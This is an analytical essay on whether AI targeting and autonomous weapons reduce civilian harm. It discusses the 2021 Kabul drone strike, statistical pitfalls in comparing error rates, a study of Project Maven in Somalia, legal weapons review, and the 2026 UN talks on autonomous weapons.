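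On 29 August 2021, near the end of the evacuation of Kabul, American drone crews followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because they believed its driver was helping to prepare a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives in his car were probably water containers. They fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. Investigators who reviewed the video could see a child at the scene two minutes before the launch.

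The Kabul strike is strong evidence that human judgement and plenty of time aren't enough to prevent mistakes. A program trained to look for children might have noticed one that the crew missed. But the two cases, like the Patriot shootdowns, can't show whether machines or people do better overall, because they don't show how often a pilot or drone crew correctly held fire.

A fair comparison needs error rates per engagement, and the engagements must take place in similar conditions. Here are invented results for human crews and an autonomous weapon with 500 engagements each:

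| | Human crews | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 1 error in 100 (1%) | 8 errors in 400 (2%) |
| Towns | 40 errors in 400 (10%) | 15 errors in 100 (15%) |
| Total | 41 errors in 500 (8.2%) | 23 errors in 500 (4.6%) |

The weapon's overall error rate is little more than half the crews', yet it does worse than they do both on open ground and in towns. It looks better only because commanders mostly sent it where the job was easy. If both had fought half their engagements in towns, the crews would have been wrong 5.5% of the time and the weapon 8.5%. Real commanders would have good reason to give the easy jobs to the machine, so this distortion is likely to appear in any record of actual use. Engagements in which nobody fires should also count as opportunities for error. Otherwise a cautious crew gets no credit for the targets it correctly left alone.

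The comparison must also allow for one flaw repeating in every copy of a model. Suppose the 500 engagements consist of 50 in each of ten settings. If copies of a model tend to succeed or fail together in a setting, 50 results from one place contain much less information than 50 independent ones. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent results as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of engagements, m is the number in each setting, and ρ measures how alike the results within a setting are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.2, the 500 engagements are worth only about 46 independent ones. With ρ at 0.02, they are worth about 253. An army that wants to know whether the weapon is safer than its crews should therefore collect results from many more settings, because more shots in the same ten would add little.

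Human errors can also be correlated, though usually less than those of identical models. In Kuwait, one mistaken belief apparently led to the loss of three aircraft. Crews who receive the same training or false report may all make the same mistake.

Machines can also work alongside people instead of replacing them. A useful test then compares a crew alone, a crew with the model, and the model alone, and includes the effects of automation bias in the results for the crew with the model. In Kabul, a model that warned the crew about a child could have helped without the power to fire.

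### Does AI make targeting more precise?

If AI helps soldiers to find the right targets and avoid bystanders, refusing to use it could cost civilian lives. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tests this claim with records from Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Airwars, which published the study with The Intercept, collects and grades reports of civilian harm. The study compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. These are its main figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), with deaths per strike worked out from them:

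| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 9 in 64 to roughly 31 in 153, but the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the increase could be due to chance.

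A change in the rules could also be the cause. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Even without AI, looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more harm per strike. They may also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

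The strike data have other weaknesses. Several armed forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that observers may wrongly attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Official figures are no substitute, since the US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, counting only cases with fair evidence or official confirmation. The two death counts in the study add up to 104, more than Airwars' lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the study presumably includes some less certain reports.

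The study's largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Maven may have played no part in many of the 153. The study therefore can't show that Maven caused any of the additional deaths, and Shabibi is right to conclude only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. To find out whether Maven contributed, researchers would need a list of the strikes that used it, or a comparison with a similar country where the rules loosened but Maven wasn't introduced. If harm per strike rose just as much there, the looser rules would be the more likely explanation.

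The evidence that automation reduces harm is better for defence. Patriot did well against missiles in 2003, and Ukraine's interceptors destroy drones that would otherwise hit soldiers or towns. In both cases, the incoming weapon's flight towards its target helps identify it as a threat. Choosing whom to attack on the ground is a different task, so success at interception is weak evidence that automation can do it well.

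"Precision" can also mean either hitting the point aimed at or hitting the right target. The missile in Kabul hit exactly where its operators aimed but killed the wrong people. Shabibi describes a similar danger in the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat.

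Even if AI makes strikes more accurate, it might not reduce the total harm. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but led to three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians would die. Commanders who claim that AI protects civilians should publish both the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike.

### What the laws of war assume

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires states to review whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

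Both duties assume that someone can predict roughly what a weapon will do. An artillery shell may land 50 metres from its target, but tests can establish how widely shells scatter, and a commander can use the result to keep fire away from a school. A trained model has no error rate that holds everywhere. It may be right 95% of the time in one province and 40% in the next, for reasons that neither the reviewer nor the commander can see.

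Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, identifies several points at which unpredictable behaviour causes legal problems. Reviewers may approve a weapon without knowing how it will behave in the field. A commander may activate it lawfully, but its behaviour may make the judgement behind that decision out of date minutes later. Precautions are also hard to choose when nobody knows which mistakes to guard against. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty to review weapons covers decision-support systems.

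Kwik imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians because a pattern on the local clothing, seen from one angle, confuses the model. The army had tested the drones on typical clothing from the region, but not from that angle. Nobody was reckless, so the law would probably treat the first deaths as an accident. Several platoons then have the same accident. Kwik argues that the spirit of the law requires armies to take all feasible steps to keep it from happening again once they could know about the problem.

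He proposes repeating the legal review as new evidence arrives, and having units in the field report failures, learn from one another's reports and adjust how they use the system. Suppose 20 platoons each carry out ten attacks a month, and the flaw causes one wrongful attack in 100. A single platoon would see about one such case in ten months and could easily dismiss it as bad luck. All 20 together would see about two a month, so an army that pooled their reports and suspended the drones after the second case could stop these attacks within weeks.

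This proposal is sensible, but it depends on armies finding out whom they hit. If they recognised only one wrongful attack in 18, the second report would take about 18 months. That rate is close to the ratio of the five deaths the US military confirms in Somalia to Airwars' lower estimate of 91. Missing links between databases can also stop a warning from reaching anyone, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike. Kwik's framework can't help the victims of the first failure, and he presents it as best practice rather than a binding duty under existing law.

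### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. The United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, want a binding agreement. In August 2026 they called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

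The ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to addressing the failures that brittle models cause, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. If it required operators to predict every outcome, it would ban artillery. If it only required them to know an average error rate, it would allow a vehicle detector tested in summer to be used in snow. Negotiators would have to specify the conditions in which operators must be able to predict the outcome, and how accurately. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* stresses the related problem that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike.

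Support for international rules looked broad before the treaty's review conference in November. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. A group of seven countries wanted a draft treaty by 2027, and a Peruvian diplomat due to chair part of the conference proposed 2028 as a compromise.

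But the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

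Russia is right that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants already applies to autonomous weapons. But existing law doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what a commander must know about a model before using it. A new agreement could settle these questions even if it banned very little.

Checking that states obey would be much harder. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what a trained model will do. A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be physically identical, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave.
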